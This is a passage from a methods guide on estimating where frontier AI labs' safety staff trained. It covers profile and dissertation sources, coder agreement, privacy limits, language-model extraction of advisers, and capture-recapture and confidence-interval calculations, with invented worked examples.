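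An estimator can find the cause of an odd entry by opening the paper that produced it. A medical paper with no familiar co-authors suggests that the profile mixes two people. If the paper belongs to the right person but the PDF doesn't print the institution beside that person's name, the software misread the affiliation or copied it from elsewhere. If the PDF prints it there, the person's connection to the institution is real.

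The most dangerous error for a safety roster is an affiliation copied from a co-author, because it looks plausible. A lab employee who writes one paper with Berkeley researchers may be wrongly listed as affiliated with Berkeley. These errors inflate the shares of the universities that collaborate most with the labs.

### Why affiliations cannot stand in for degrees

Even a flawless affiliation history would be a poor guide to education. Most people publish nothing during their first degree, so the history omits that university. A doctorate, a postdoctoral post and a summer visit all produce the same affiliation line on a paper. The listed university may also not be the one that awarded the degree, as happened when Jonna Pihl followed an adviser to New York.

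People with only one paper have no affiliation history to trace. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, used affiliations to follow researchers from universities into industry. They collected 786,118 AI papers with 1,165,913 apparent authors, of whom only 294,000 had more than one paper. They considered the author count implausibly high and limited most of their analysis to people whose activity they could observe over five years. That rule is sensible for studying career moves, but it would remove many junior researchers from a safety roster.

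Affiliations are still useful as leads. If someone's early papers come from Toronto, an estimator knows which department's pages to search for a degree.

### Better sources, from most to least trustworthy

**CVs and personal websites** usually give degrees with dates, and often the adviser. Many are out of date, but this matters less for education than for employment, since a CV from 2022 is still good evidence of a doctorate finished in 2020.

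**OpenReview**, which many machine-learning conferences use for peer review, asks people for their career and education history, advisers and other close contacts so that conferences can avoid conflicts of interest. This gives authors a reason to keep recent years accurate, but little reason to add an old first degree. **ORCID** records have fields for education and employment, which their owners can leave empty or keep private.

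**University pages**, such as a research group's list of members, are valuable because someone other than the researcher wrote them. They are good evidence of who supervised whom. But they often show that a person enrolled and not whether they graduated, and an old page can list someone as a student for years after they left.

**LinkedIn** probably covers the most people, including staff who have never published, but nobody routinely checks the degrees that its users list.

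**Commercial workforce data** is the least trustworthy source for individuals. Companies such as Revelio Labs compile it largely from public profiles, so it has the same faults as those profiles, plus errors from automatic sorting. If LinkedIn and a workforce database agree on a degree, the two records usually count as only one piece of evidence.

### How complete the profiles are

*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a study of about 1.6 million AI professionals by the European think tank Interface, describes who is missing from Revelio's data. Coverage of China was so weak that Interface left the country out. Countries with stronger data-protection norms may have fewer public profiles, and the data probably overrepresent office workers who are active online. Interface gives the likely direction of these gaps but does not measure their size. It reasonably expects the data to cover AI professionals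 better than most workers, though some safety and security staff have good reasons to avoid publicity.

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) looked for the CVs and websites of authors at the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. Of the 681 people in the final sample, they could not establish the year of the doctorate for 185 (27%), but the country of work was missing for only 32 (5%). The share of people with missing education details could be higher on a lab roster that includes people who do not publish.

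An estimator can measure how complete LinkedIn profiles are by comparing them with full CVs for the people who have both. Suppose that 40 people have CVs, 20 with American doctorates and 20 with doctorates from elsewhere. If LinkedIn lists 18 of the American doctorates but only 12 of the others, a study that relied on it would put the American share at 18 of 30, or 60%, instead of 50%. The same comparison can test whether completeness varies by seniority or type of job. People who publish a CV are probably also more careful with their profiles, so the check is likely to overstate LinkedIn's completeness.

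Each common fault in a profile affects the estimate differently:

| Fault | Effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No education listed | Adds unknowns, possibly more from some countries or kinds of job | Look for a CV or OpenReview profile, or ask the person |
| Vague job title | Puts other staff on the roster or leaves safety staff off it | Find a team page, a paper or a description of the work |
| Late update after a move | Keeps former staff on the roster and leaves new hires listed as students | Compare with recent papers and announcements |
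| Unfinished degree that looks finished | Overstates universities whose students leave early for the labs | Look for a dissertation |
| Deleted or hidden profile | Loses people who avoid publicity, who may differ in role or origin | Note the date and look for another source |

Job titles can be misleading even in careful studies. Abdalla and colleagues sorted the titles on CVs into standard categories and put "Senior Member of Technical Staff" under senior developers. That rule could misclassify an alignment researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI as a software engineer.

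Unfinished degrees are harder to spot. If a profile lists a doctorate at Stanford from 2021 to 2024, the person may have finished the degree, left for a lab, or entered an expected graduation date and never updated it. A lab job that starts in the third year of an American doctorate is a reason to check whether the person finished.

### Recording what nobody could find

A blank cell can mean that a person has no doctorate, that a search found nothing or that nobody searched. The rules Abdalla and colleagues used to annotate industry ties are a good model for distinguishing these cases. Annotators could write "No" only if they had enough information to support it. For example, they would write "No" for a professor whose website listed talks but none at companies, and "Unknown" for a professor whose website had no list of talks.

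For education, an estimator could use these codes:

- *University named*: a source states the degree and where the person took it.
- *Left* or *in progress*: a source shows doctoral study without a completed degree.
- *No doctorate*: the person says so, or a full CV covers the years since the first degree and includes no doctoral study.
- *Unknown*: the annotator searched an agreed list of sources and found too little to decide.
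- *Not searched*: nobody has looked yet.

A study of education should not adopt the 2023 rule that let annotators judge what was likely for a given type of person, for example that a professor with 20 years' experience must have won some grants. Under that rule, annotators could assume that an interpretability researcher has a doctorate and that a safeguards engineer does not, but who has a doctorate is one of the things the study is meant to find out.

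Abdalla and colleagues also told annotators to take a person's current workplace from the paper if nothing else was clear. A study of education should not fall back on printed affiliations, because it would record false degrees for people whose education is unknown.

Confusing "no doctorate" with "unknown" could misclassify many people. In the 2023 study, 48% of the authors with online profiles had no doctorate, most of them because they were still students.

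### Lookup by language-model agents

A language model with web search can look up hundreds of people quickly, but published accuracy figures are often for a different task. Interface used a language model to sort professional profiles into three levels of AI expertise, and the model's labels matched human labels for 80 of 100 test profiles. With a test of that size, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 71% and 87%. The model was given each profile, so the figure does not account for the risk of finding the wrong person.

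Interface argues that its overall patterns are reliable despite errors in individual cases. That holds only if the errors roughly cancel out. Suppose 20 of the 100 people on a roster trained at university A, and an agent misses 2 of them and gets 8 of the other 80 wrong. The agent is right about 90 people, but its total for A is 18 if it assigns none of those 8 to A and 24 if it assigns 6 of them there. An agent that guesses when it finds nothing may well favour famous universities, so a study should report how many people the agent wrongly assigned to each university as well as its overall accuracy.

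To reduce the risk, the agent should return the page's address and the exact sentence that names the degree, and a program should confirm that the sentence appears on the page. The instructions should allow "unknown" as an answer and forbid inferring a degree from an affiliation. An estimator should test the agent on at least 100 people whose education is known, including some with common names and some with little information online. Running the same model twice is not an independent check, since both runs can choose the same wrong namesake.

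### Double coding and Cohen's kappa

Human coders also make mistakes, and the usual check is to have two people code the same names independently. Abdalla and colleagues had an extra annotator recode 20 people. The two sets of answers matched for 90% of the countries of work, 80% of the web pages chosen and 75% of the doctorate years. In most disagreements, one annotator found a value and the other wrote "Unknown". Because the sample is small, 15 matches out of 20 are compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 53% to 89%.

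Simple percentages can also flatter the coders. If each of them assigned 5% of people to a university at random, they would still agree about 90% of the time, because both would usually write "elsewhere". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. In this invented example, two coders look up the same 50 people:

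| | Coder 2: university A | Coder 2: elsewhere | Coder 2: unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder 1: university A** | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| **Coder 1: elsewhere** | 1 | 24 | 5 | 30 |
| **Coder 1: unknown** | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| **Total** | 10 | 28 | 12 | 50 |

The coders agree on 8 + 24 + 6 = 38 people, or 76%. Chance agreement is the sum, across categories, of the product of the two coders' shares: (0.20 × 0.20) + (0.60 × 0.56) + (0.20 × 0.24) = 0.424. Kappa is then (0.76 − 0.424) ÷ (1 − 0.424), or about 0.58.

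The table shows that the coders rarely contradict each other, even though a kappa of 0.58 is mediocre. In 10 of their 12 disagreements, one coder marked "unknown". They agree on 32 of the 34 people for whom both found an answer, and kappa for this group is about 0.85. The remedy is therefore to search longer for the education of the people for whom only one coder found an answer. If most disagreements had been between A and elsewhere, the coders would have needed a clearer rule about which degree counts.

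High agreement between coders does not prove that their answers are right, because two coders who read the same LinkedIn profile will both accept an unfinished doctorate as a completed one. Checking a sample of their answers against a source that neither used, such as a dissertation, can reveal errors they share.

### Legal and ethical limits

A file that links named people to their employers and degrees contains personal data, even if every fact in it was already public. Abdalla and colleagues concluded that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required them to tell people about the file and let them withdraw. They emailed everyone in their sample of 701. Nine people asked to be removed, and the team also removed 11 whom it could not reach. Six people sent updated CVs, which slightly improved the data. The United Kingdom has similar rules, which matter for a study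 of Google DeepMind's London staff.

Scraping, or copying web pages automatically, can breach a site's user agreement even when it doesn't break hacking law. In hiQ v. LinkedIn, a US appeals court ruled in 2022 that scraping public profiles might well not violate the federal law against computer hacking. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ, an analytics company, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. For a roster of a hundred people, looking up profiles by hand avoids most of the problem, though data-protection law still applies to the notes.

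A study may need to withhold details that it could legally publish. A first degree can suggest someone's nationality, and a table of safety staff with their employers and past universities could help people who want to harass or impersonate them. Abdalla and colleagues kept their file on a secure server, planned to delete it six months after publication and did not plot groups of fewer than five people. A study of lab safety staff will have many groups that small, which it can combine as "other universities". If a table withholds only one number but includes the total, readers can work out the missing number by subtraction.

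Withholding names also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors. They could spot the contradictions in the DeepSeek histories only because Zegart and Johnston printed names. A reasonable compromise is to publish the coding rules, the list of source documents and the totals, and to let reviewers inspect the file with names under an agreement not to share it. When someone withdraws, the study team should delete that person's details but still report the number of withdrawals, because the people who left may have trained at different universities from those who stayed.

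## Tracing training through dissertations and graduate lists

A profile may list a doctorate that its owner never finished, and it often leaves out the adviser. A dissertation is better evidence on both points, because students must submit one to earn the degree, and in the United States the graduate school usually reviews it before it enters an archive. Unlike a roster of lab staff, a full list of a department's dissertations includes graduates who never worked at a lab, so an estimator can use it to work out what share of the department's graduates went into lab safety work.

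### What the title page settles

The title page of Dylan Hadfield-Menell's *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), for example, gives the degree (doctor of philosophy), subject (computer science), university (UC Berkeley) and date (summer 2021). It also lists Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan as co-chairs of the committee, with Pieter Abbeel and Ken Goldberg as members. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT, so he would not be on a lab roster, but Berkeley theses by lab employees follow the same template.

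Even this page gives only the field of the degree, "Computer Science", while the department at Berkeley also covers electrical engineering. Databases can also be less reliable about departments. *Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2024) studied economics doctorates from eight American universities and found that ProQuest, the largest commercial database of dissertations, identified the university more reliably than the department.

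The committee chair is usually the adviser, but other people may also have supervised the student. Introducing a podcast interview, Filan (2021) described Hadfield-Menell as advised by Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, although the thesis's title page lists Abbeel only as a committee member. Filan had talked with Hadfield-Menell at length during his own doctorate, so he was probably right. An estimator can record both the chairs and any other advisers but should count only the chairs in the main figure. Every Berkeley thesis lists its chairs, but few students give interviews, so adding advisers from interviews would favour those with famous students.

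The counting rule can determine whether an adviser gets any credit. On the title page of Gleave's *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), Russell is the only chair and Dragan is a member. Dragan gets credit for one of these two students if only chairs count, and for both if every committee member counts. Some studies keep only the first adviser in the ProQuest record, as *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (2025) did for a sample of professors. Under that rule, Dragan would get credit for neither student if ProQuest lists the names in the same order as the title page.

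### What the acknowledgments add

Acknowledgments can name lab mates, internship hosts, funders and mentors outside the university, most of whom appear nowhere else in the thesis. Lab mates' names help establish which research group a student belonged to and help build a list of the group's graduates. An internship may be a student's first contact with an AI lab. A mentor at another institution may have influenced a student's safety research more than the official adviser did.

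It is often unclear from a dissertation's acknowledgments what the author is thanking someone for. In his 1989 Princeton dissertation, quoted in the *Appendix to “Dissertation Paths”* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2024), the economist Joshua Angrist thanks three committee members for their help and seven other people for useful comments, as well as a research section at Princeton, its administrator and two foundations. He doesn't use the word "advisor", and he mentions the economics department only as a source of money. ProQuest lists Orley Ashenfelter as the adviser and the other two, David Card and Whitney Newey, as committee members, but this can't be established from the acknowledgments alone.

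An acknowledgment of "colleagues at DeepMind" in an AI thesis might refer to a paid internship, a joint paper or a few conversations. An estimator should therefore look for a second source, such as a CV with dates or a paper with a footnote about the internship, before recording a job or a period of training.

Students also have reasons to mention some people and not others. Seckin and Varol (2022), in *Academic support network reflects doctoral experience and productivity*, point out that students can use acknowledgments to show a connection with respected academics. They analysed 26,236 acknowledgments from dissertations written between 2000 and 2020, 99% of them from the United States. Their software looked for roles and types of institution, and found 144 that appeared in at least 50 dissertations. Academic supporters were the largest group, averaging about nine mentions per acknowledgment.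 They usually appeared near the beginning, and families near the end.

These results suggest where in the text to look for an adviser, but they don't show how accurately software can pick out the adviser's name from the nine or so academic mentions. Students at higher-ranked universities mentioned more people, so a search of acknowledgments for links to labs or well-known mentors will probably find more links for them, even if their real connections are no closer. Students in mathematics and computer science were a little less likely than others to mention friends and colleagues, so the absence of a lab mate's name is weak evidence that two people were in different groups.

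Finding the acknowledgments page can be difficult. *Thanking the World* (2024), a study of library science theses, used a simple script that extracted the acknowledgments from only about a third of the files, and the researchers had to extract others by hand. Seckin and Varol also used simple rules, such as accepting a page whose first word was "Acknowledgements". They report collecting 26,264 doctoral dissertations, only 28 more than the number of acknowledgments they analysed. Newer files are easier to read than scans from the 1960s, but a success rate of 99.9% is implausible unless they had already removed dissertations without acknowledgments. Rules written for American theses may also work badly elsewhere. Yang, Han and Zhuang (2025), in *What do the differences and commonalities in doctoral dissertation acknowledgments across disciplines*, found that Chinese students' acknowledgments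 often contain emotional reflections and differ by discipline.

### Backward, from a lab employee to a thesis

To trace someone backward, an estimator starts with a name on the roster and looks for the thesis:

1. Take the likely university and year from a CV, a profile or the person's early papers.
2. Search the university's own repository, such as eScholarship for the University of California or DSpace for MIT.
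3. Search ProQuest by name, university and a range of years.
4. Compare the thesis topic, the adviser and any co-authors with the papers that put the person on the roster.
5. Copy the details from the title page and save the address of the record.
6. If the thesis does not turn up, try national thesis catalogues and genealogy databases, then code the result as unknown.

Sometimes one page provides most of the information needed to trace a researcher's training. In January 2021 the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley, posted *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation*, which gives the thesis title, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, and Shah's new job as a research scientist on DeepMind's technical AGI safety team. Anyone can use the title to find the thesis record, and the job details leave little risk of confusing Shah with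 a namesake. Few junior researchers get such a notice, so the fourth step matters more for them.

Searching both ProQuest and the university repository is worthwhile because their contents differ. ProQuest has records for most MIT graduates, but MIT has not routinely sent it the full texts. Angrist and Diederichs had to get those from MIT's repository, DSpace, where they found 72% of the theses they wanted. For the other seven universities, ProQuest had between 84% and just over 92% of the theses they wanted. An estimator who relied only on ProQuest PDFs would miss adviser details more often for MIT graduates than for graduates of the other universities.

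Genealogy databases record who trained whom. Volunteers contribute to one of these, the Academic Family Tree. *Multi-Disciplinal, Large Scale Mentorship Dataset and Demographics* (Miura, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had 876,304 researchers and about 1.8 million links. The database gives a degree for only 53.6% of the researchers, and its links include undergraduate mentoring as well as doctoral supervision. It overrepresents researchers who publish a lot, those in the United States and the United Kingdom, and those in neuroscience, the field where the project began. A junior engineer at a lab is much less likely to be in it than a well-known professor.

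The Mathematics Genealogy Project, which also covers related fields, added only about 30 adviser names to the economics study, partly because Angrist and Diederichs searched it only for students of advisers with at least three papers in economics journals. Both databases take some records from ProQuest, so agreement among the three sources may not be independent evidence.

### Forward, from a list of graduates to their jobs

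Forward tracing means listing everyone who earned a doctorate in a department or research group, then looking up where each of them works. The list must not depend on what people did afterwards, so dissertation records are a better starting point than a page about successful alumni.

In *Career Transitions and Trajectories*, Safavi, Davoodi and Koutra (2018) took graduates of 50 leading American computer science programmes from ProQuest and matched them to LinkedIn profiles. They collected the careers of about 10,000 people who had graduated between the 1970s and 2015, and kept 6,781 after checking employers and discarding suspicious profiles. Nearly 15% had worked at Google. In an average year, 57% of new graduates went straight into industry.

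Starting from ProQuest made fake profiles unlikely, but it did not make the sample complete. The 10,000 did not include people without a public profile, and the checks removed about a third of the 10,000. Safavi and colleagues report that the yearly number of graduates in their data has a correlation of 0.75 with the Taulbee Survey, an annual count of computing doctorates. This supports the trend but does not show that the sample is complete, because a sample that missed half of the graduates every year would follow the survey perfectly. The sample could also be wrong about where graduates work if, for example, safety researchers hide their profiles more often than other people do.

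Some of the study's shortcuts would also cause errors in a study of labs. Safavi and colleagues grouped all parts of a company under one name, which would merge Google DeepMind with the rest of Google. They assigned any university listed without a campus to its main campus, so "University of Michigan" became Ann Arbor. Treating "University of California" the same way could credit Berkeley with graduates of Los Angeles or San Diego. The data also end before Anthropic existed, so they are useful only as a model for a new search.

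A department's placement list, which gives the jobs its graduates took, can save much of this work. If it gives only first jobs, it omits people who entered safety later and still includes people who have since left the field. In the computing data, the average stay with an industry employer was 4.65 years, so many entries from 2018 will be out of date. Some departments also keep fuller records than they publish. Angrist and Diederichs asked all eight universities for theirs and received about 3,300 records from six, while Princeton and Stanford refused or ignored repeated requests. The records mostly covered recent years and left out some advisers.

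Many large datasets of doctoral careers are no help because they follow only academic jobs. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, 2026) analyses 250,838 pairs of advisers and students at 312 American universities, but the career outcome it measures is a faculty position in the United States within five years. That measure doesn't distinguish a graduate who joined Anthropic from one who left research.

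Searching by subject label can also select the wrong graduates. Students choose their own subject labels in ProQuest, and one label can cover several departments. Of the 9,645 graduates in the economics study, whose theses nearly all carried the economics label, 1,238 came from related programmes such as finance and 1,638 from unrelated ones such as history. The share from outside the economics department ranged from 19% at Northwestern to 43% at Stanford. A forward study of "artificial intelligence" theses would probably have the same problem, and would miss safety researchers who wrote their theses in physics or statistics. It is safer to choose the department or adviser first and use subject labels only to check for omissions.

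### Why the two directions give different shares

The two searches can find the same people and still produce very different percentages. In this invented example, two research groups have sent graduates into safety work at the frontier labs, and a complete roster of those labs' safety staff has 200 names:

| | Doctoral graduates, 2016–2025 | Now in lab safety work | Share of the group's graduates | Share of the labs' safety staff |
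|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 10 | 10 of 40 (25%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Group B | 8 | 4 | 4 of 8 (50%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |

A student who wants to work in lab safety might care more about the share of a group's graduates who do so, which is higher for Group B. Someone worried that the labs draw on too few groups needs the share of lab safety staff who come from each group, which is higher for Group A. "A quarter of Group A's graduates work in lab safety" sounds similar to "a quarter of lab safety researchers come from Group A", but the second claim would require 50 people instead of 10.

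The roster omits the 30 Group A graduates who did something else, so only forward tracing gives the 25%. The 5% requires backward tracing because the two lists of graduates omit the 186 staff who trained elsewhere. Forward tracing could give both figures only if it covered every university the labs hire from, as well as staff without doctorates.

The two searches also need to use the same definitions. If a lab employee finished a doctorate in Group A in 2012, the backward count rises to 11, but the forward count stays at 10 because it covers only 2016 to 2025. The forward count will be higher if it includes former lab safety staff and the roster lists only current staff.

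Checking a roster against one university's graduates is a good way to test the roster's coverage, but adding the new names can inflate that university's share. Suppose a roster has 100 people, 20 of them from university A, and a search of A's graduates finds five more safety researchers. Adding them raises A's share from 20% to 24% (25 of 105). If the roster had missed the same proportion of staff from everywhere else, the full staff would be 125 people and A's share would still be 20%. The five names belong in the main figure only if the estimator has searched the other universities' graduates just as thoroughly.

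### Extracting advisers from thousands of theses

For a roster of 100 people, someone can read every title page in a few days. A forward study of several departments may involve thousands of theses, so software is worth considering.

Angrist and Diederichs used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to look for advisers missing from the databases. Most economics students have about three advisers, but ProQuest often lists only one, and even with the other databases the study had fewer than three for about half of the graduates. Angrist and Diederichs gave the model up to roughly the first 12 double-spaced pages of each thesis and asked for up to three advisers and any other committee members. For Karyn Model, a Harvard graduate, ProQuest listed only Angrist, and GPT-4 correctly added Richard Freeman and Lawrence Katz.

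About 1,250 students, or about 13% of the full sample, still had missing advisers, so the team reviewed their dissertations by hand. The 13% counts only missing names, not wrong ones, so it is not an error rate. Angrist and Diederichs describe the results as good but give no accuracy figure. They found that a more detailed prompt produced fewer false advisers but missed more real ones.

Tolman (2026), in *Research Methodology*, compared data ChatGPT extracted from educational leadership dissertations with hand-coded data from 400 dissertations. The summary describes the early results as accurate but, again, gives no percentage, so anyone using a language model for this needs to test it on the theses they are studying.

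Such a test should count false names and missed names separately. If 100 theses name 130 advisers and the model returns 120 names, 114 of them correct, 95% of its answers are right but it found only 88% of the advisers. A study of which groups supply the labs should also check whether the missed advisers are mostly second advisers, since that would understate how many researchers come from the groups of professors who usually co-supervise.

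The economics prompt would need changes for computer science. The model's aim was to find three advisers, and the team counted committee members as advisers when there were fewer than three. Computer science students more often have one or two advisers, so the economics method could list Abbeel or Goldberg as a third adviser on Hadfield-Menell's thesis. GPT-4 returned all three committee members as advisers for Angrist's own dissertation. That may suit economics, but it would link many computer science students to groups where they never worked. A better prompt would have the model list chairs and members separately, and use the acknowledgments only when the title page does not identify a chair.

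### People whose theses are missing

Thesis searches miss most people who never began a doctorate, and they may be a large part of a lab's staff. Some will have written a master's thesis, and ProQuest holds many of those, but many master's programmes do not require one. A failed search is weak evidence that someone has no doctorate.

People who left a doctorate early, or who may still finish one, are harder to find. According to an undated MATS profile, Micah Carroll works on OpenAI's safety team while on leave from a doctorate at Berkeley. Until he files a thesis, a backward search will not find one, and a forward search that starts from Berkeley's dissertations will not include him. A forward search can instead start from old copies of the group's member pages and count everyone who began a doctorate there. For a backward search, the estimator can apply the study's rule for unfinished doctorates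 and look for the thesis again just before publication.

Some finished theses are also missing or closed to readers. Students can delay publication with an embargo, which often hides the text but leaves the title and university visible. ProQuest omits students who choose to withhold their dissertation information. To find them, Angrist and Diederichs used an annual list of new economics doctorates, which added about 120 people. All the other sources together added about 3% to the ProQuest total, so the gap was small for these eight universities. The Taulbee Survey can show whether a list of computing doctorates is too short overall, but its counts don't identify who is missing.

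The gap is much larger outside North America. ProQuest has more than 5.5 million dissertations from thousands of universities, according to *The prominent and heterogeneous gender disparities in scientific novelty* (2024), but most of them are American, according to *Can Google Scholar and Mendeley help to assess the scholarly impacts* (2019). A study that relied on ProQuest would miss more foreign doctorates than American ones, and so would overstate the American share.

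Aboucaya and Jasim (2026), in *Doctoral Theses in France (1985-2025)*, compared the alternatives in Europe:

| Country | What an estimator can get | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| France | Supervisors and jury members for theses defended since 1985, and some theses still in preparation | Universities report some theses late |
| Spain | Supervisors and committee members for theses since 1976 | No consistent identifiers for people |
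| Germany | Searchable records in the national library | No committee details and no open file of all theses |
| Sweden, Portugal and the Czech Republic | National collections of thesis records | Committee details missing or inconsistent |

The French register is unusually helpful for people like Carroll because it can list a thesis before the student finishes. It often reverses first names and surnames, so it helps to search both orders. Its downloadable file dates from January 2024, and Aboucaya and Jasim had to collect newer theses separately. DART-Europe, which searched open theses across the continent and may still be recommended in older guides, closed in February 2025.

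A research group's alumni page has a different fault, because the group decides whom to include. Suppose Group A's page lists only 24 of its 40 graduates, including all 10 who went into lab safety. The share of its graduates in safety work would appear to be 42% instead of 25%. An estimator can find the other 16 by searching for every thesis the group's professors chaired. Reports to funders may also help. The contents page of Russell's *Progress Report* (2020) for the Center for Human-Compatible AI lists a section on what alumni had produced and an organisational chart. The alumni section is more likely to favour successful people, while the chart may include members who later left AI research.

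## Calculating the shares and their uncertainty

After looking up everyone on a roster, an estimator can calculate a university's share in seconds. Estimating how far that share could be from the truth takes longer, because some people's training remains unknown and other staff don't appear on any list.

In an invented example, a lab's safety papers name 120 of its staff, and its announcements and team pages name 80. Both lists include 48 of the same people, so the roster has 120 + 80 − 48 = 152 names. The estimator finds out where 128 of the 152 trained, which leaves 24 unknown. University A trained 32 of the 128.

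### Estimating how many staff are on neither list

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate the size of a population from the overlap between two lists. Biologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check what fraction of a second catch is marked. According to *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023), official statisticians first used the two-list version to estimate coverage errors in the 1950 US census.

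In the example, 48 of the 80 people in announcements (60%) also appear on papers. If the people in announcements are typical of the staff, the papers name about 60% of everyone, and the lab has 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200 safety staff. The Chapman formula adds a small correction:

estimated total = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of people on both. The estimated total is (121 × 81) ÷ 49 − 1, or about 199 people. About 47 of them are therefore on neither list, and the roster covers 76% of the total. A variance formula in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives a 95% range of roughly 172 to 226, which accounts only for chance error.

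The correction matters most for small teams. Zult, van der Heijden and Bakker (2023), in *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation*, simulated a population of 100 with about 15 people on each list. The estimates averaged 146 with the uncorrected formula and 92 with Chapman's. Chapman's formula works well only if n1 × n2 ÷ N is greater than the natural logarithm of N, where N is the true total. The invented lab meets this condition easily, with 48 against 5.3. A team of 30 with two lists of ten names narrowly misses it, with 3.3 against 3.4.

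Zult and colleagues list four assumptions behind the method:

- nobody joins or leaves the population between the two lists
- the estimator matches names correctly
- everyone has the same chance of being on a given list (it is enough for this to be true of one of the two)
- being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other.

Both lists must also contain only safety staff. Lab rosters can easily break every one of these conditions, and the errors do not all push the total in the same direction:

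| Problem | Estimated total | Effect in the example | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known people are on both lists | Too low | 199 instead of 300 | Estimate well-known and other staff separately |
| The estimator used one list to find names for the other | Too low | 199 instead of 219, if 10 of the 48 matches arose this way | Look at how the estimator found each name |
| The same person appears under two spellings | Too high | 217 instead of 199, if the estimator misses 4 matches | Compare similar names by hand |
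| Some authors left before the announcements | Too high | 199 instead of 166, if 20 of the authors had left | Restrict both lists to the same date |
| Some authors do not work on safety | Too high | The same as for 20 authors who left | Confirm each person's work |

In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) studied the problem in the second row, which occurs in health research when one service refers patients to another. They call these patients "precaptured" and show that the standard models can then be seriously wrong. In the example, the estimator can drop the ten names from the announcement list and recalculate with 70 announcements and 38 matches. In *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population*, a study of seven Cambodian cities, the researchers thought two of the opposite errors would have inflated their totals: children moving in or out during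 the two-day count, and children counted twice but not matched.

### Why well-known people make the total too low

A famous researcher is likely to appear in both papers and the news, while a junior engineer may appear in neither. This makes the two lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many people are missing.

The lab's lists would look exactly the same if it had 300 safety staff, made up as follows:

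| | Staff | On papers | In announcements | On both | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 50 | 45 | 40 | 36 | 1 |
| Others | 250 | 75 | 40 | 12 | 147 |
| Total | 300 | 120 | 80 | 48 | 148 |

Among people in announcements, 60% are on papers, compared with 40% of the whole staff, because well-known people are half of those in announcements but only a sixth of the staff. Chapman's formula again gives 199, which is 101 too few. Applying it separately to well-known people and everyone else gives about 50 and 239, or 289 in total, which is much closer to 300. An estimator could divide the roster this way by citation counts or seniority, though differences within each group would still bias the result.

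The two lists cannot show whether the lab has 199 staff or 300. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain that every such estimate depends on an untestable assumption about how the people on the lists relate to the people missing from them. Two models can fit the observed names equally well and give completely different totals. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend publishing no total if researchers cannot justify any assumption for their data.

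With two lists, the usual assumption is that the odds ratio is 1. This ratio is the odds of being in announcements for people on papers, divided by the same odds for people not on papers. The number of people on neither list is about 47 times the odds ratio, so a ratio of 2 would mean about 94 missing people and a total of 246. The odds ratio in the table above is about 3.

A third list gives some evidence about the odds ratio, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three. Suppose an open letter has 60 signatories who work on safety at the lab, of whom 24 are on both of the other lists, 14 are only on papers, 8 are only in announcements and 14 are on neither. The odds ratio among the signatories is (24 ÷ 14) ÷ (8 ÷ 14) = 3. If it is also 3 among people who did not sign, about 174 people are on none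 of the three lists. Adding the 166 names now on the roster gives a total of about 340. Nobody can check that the ratio is the same for both groups, so the estimate still rests on an untestable assumption, though a weaker one than before.

For real labs, the figure from two lists is probably best treated as a low estimate if the estimator has removed former staff, people outside safety and duplicate names. Otherwise, the figure has errors in both directions, and it is hard to tell which are larger.

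### The simple share and its confidence interval

Of the 128 people whose training is known, 32 trained at A, or 25%. Many published estimates would stop there, or add a confidence interval. The Wilson interval is a good choice because it works for small groups:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the share (0.25), n is the number of people (128) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 18% to 33%. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives meaningless results for very small counts. If a university trained none of 20 people, for example, that formula gives 0% to 0%, while Wilson's gives 0% to 16%.

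The Wilson interval describes how far chance could move the share if the 128 people were a random sample from a very large population. The lab's safety staff is much smaller than that. If the 128 were a random sample of 199 staff, they would make up most of the group being studied, and a standard correction for small populations would narrow the interval to about 20.5% to 29.5%.

But the 128 are not a random sample. They are people who appeared on a paper or in an announcement and whose education could be found, and both conditions may depend on where they trained. A larger roster would narrow the interval without reducing that bias. The interval is therefore too wide for the sampling error it measures, and it omits the selection bias, which probably matters most.

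Opinion polls have the same problem. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, examined a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. It had 1,532 respondents, about 1.4% of the voters the pollsters tried to reach. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, and the usual margin for chance error was 2.5 points. When Dominitz and Manski also allowed for knowing nothing about the people who did not respond, the margin grew to 49.3 points.

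### Lowest and highest possible shares

To calculate bounds, the estimator first assumes that none of the people with unknown training came from A, and then that all of them did:

lowest share = known A graduates ÷ all people

highest share = (known A graduates + people with unknown training) ÷ all people

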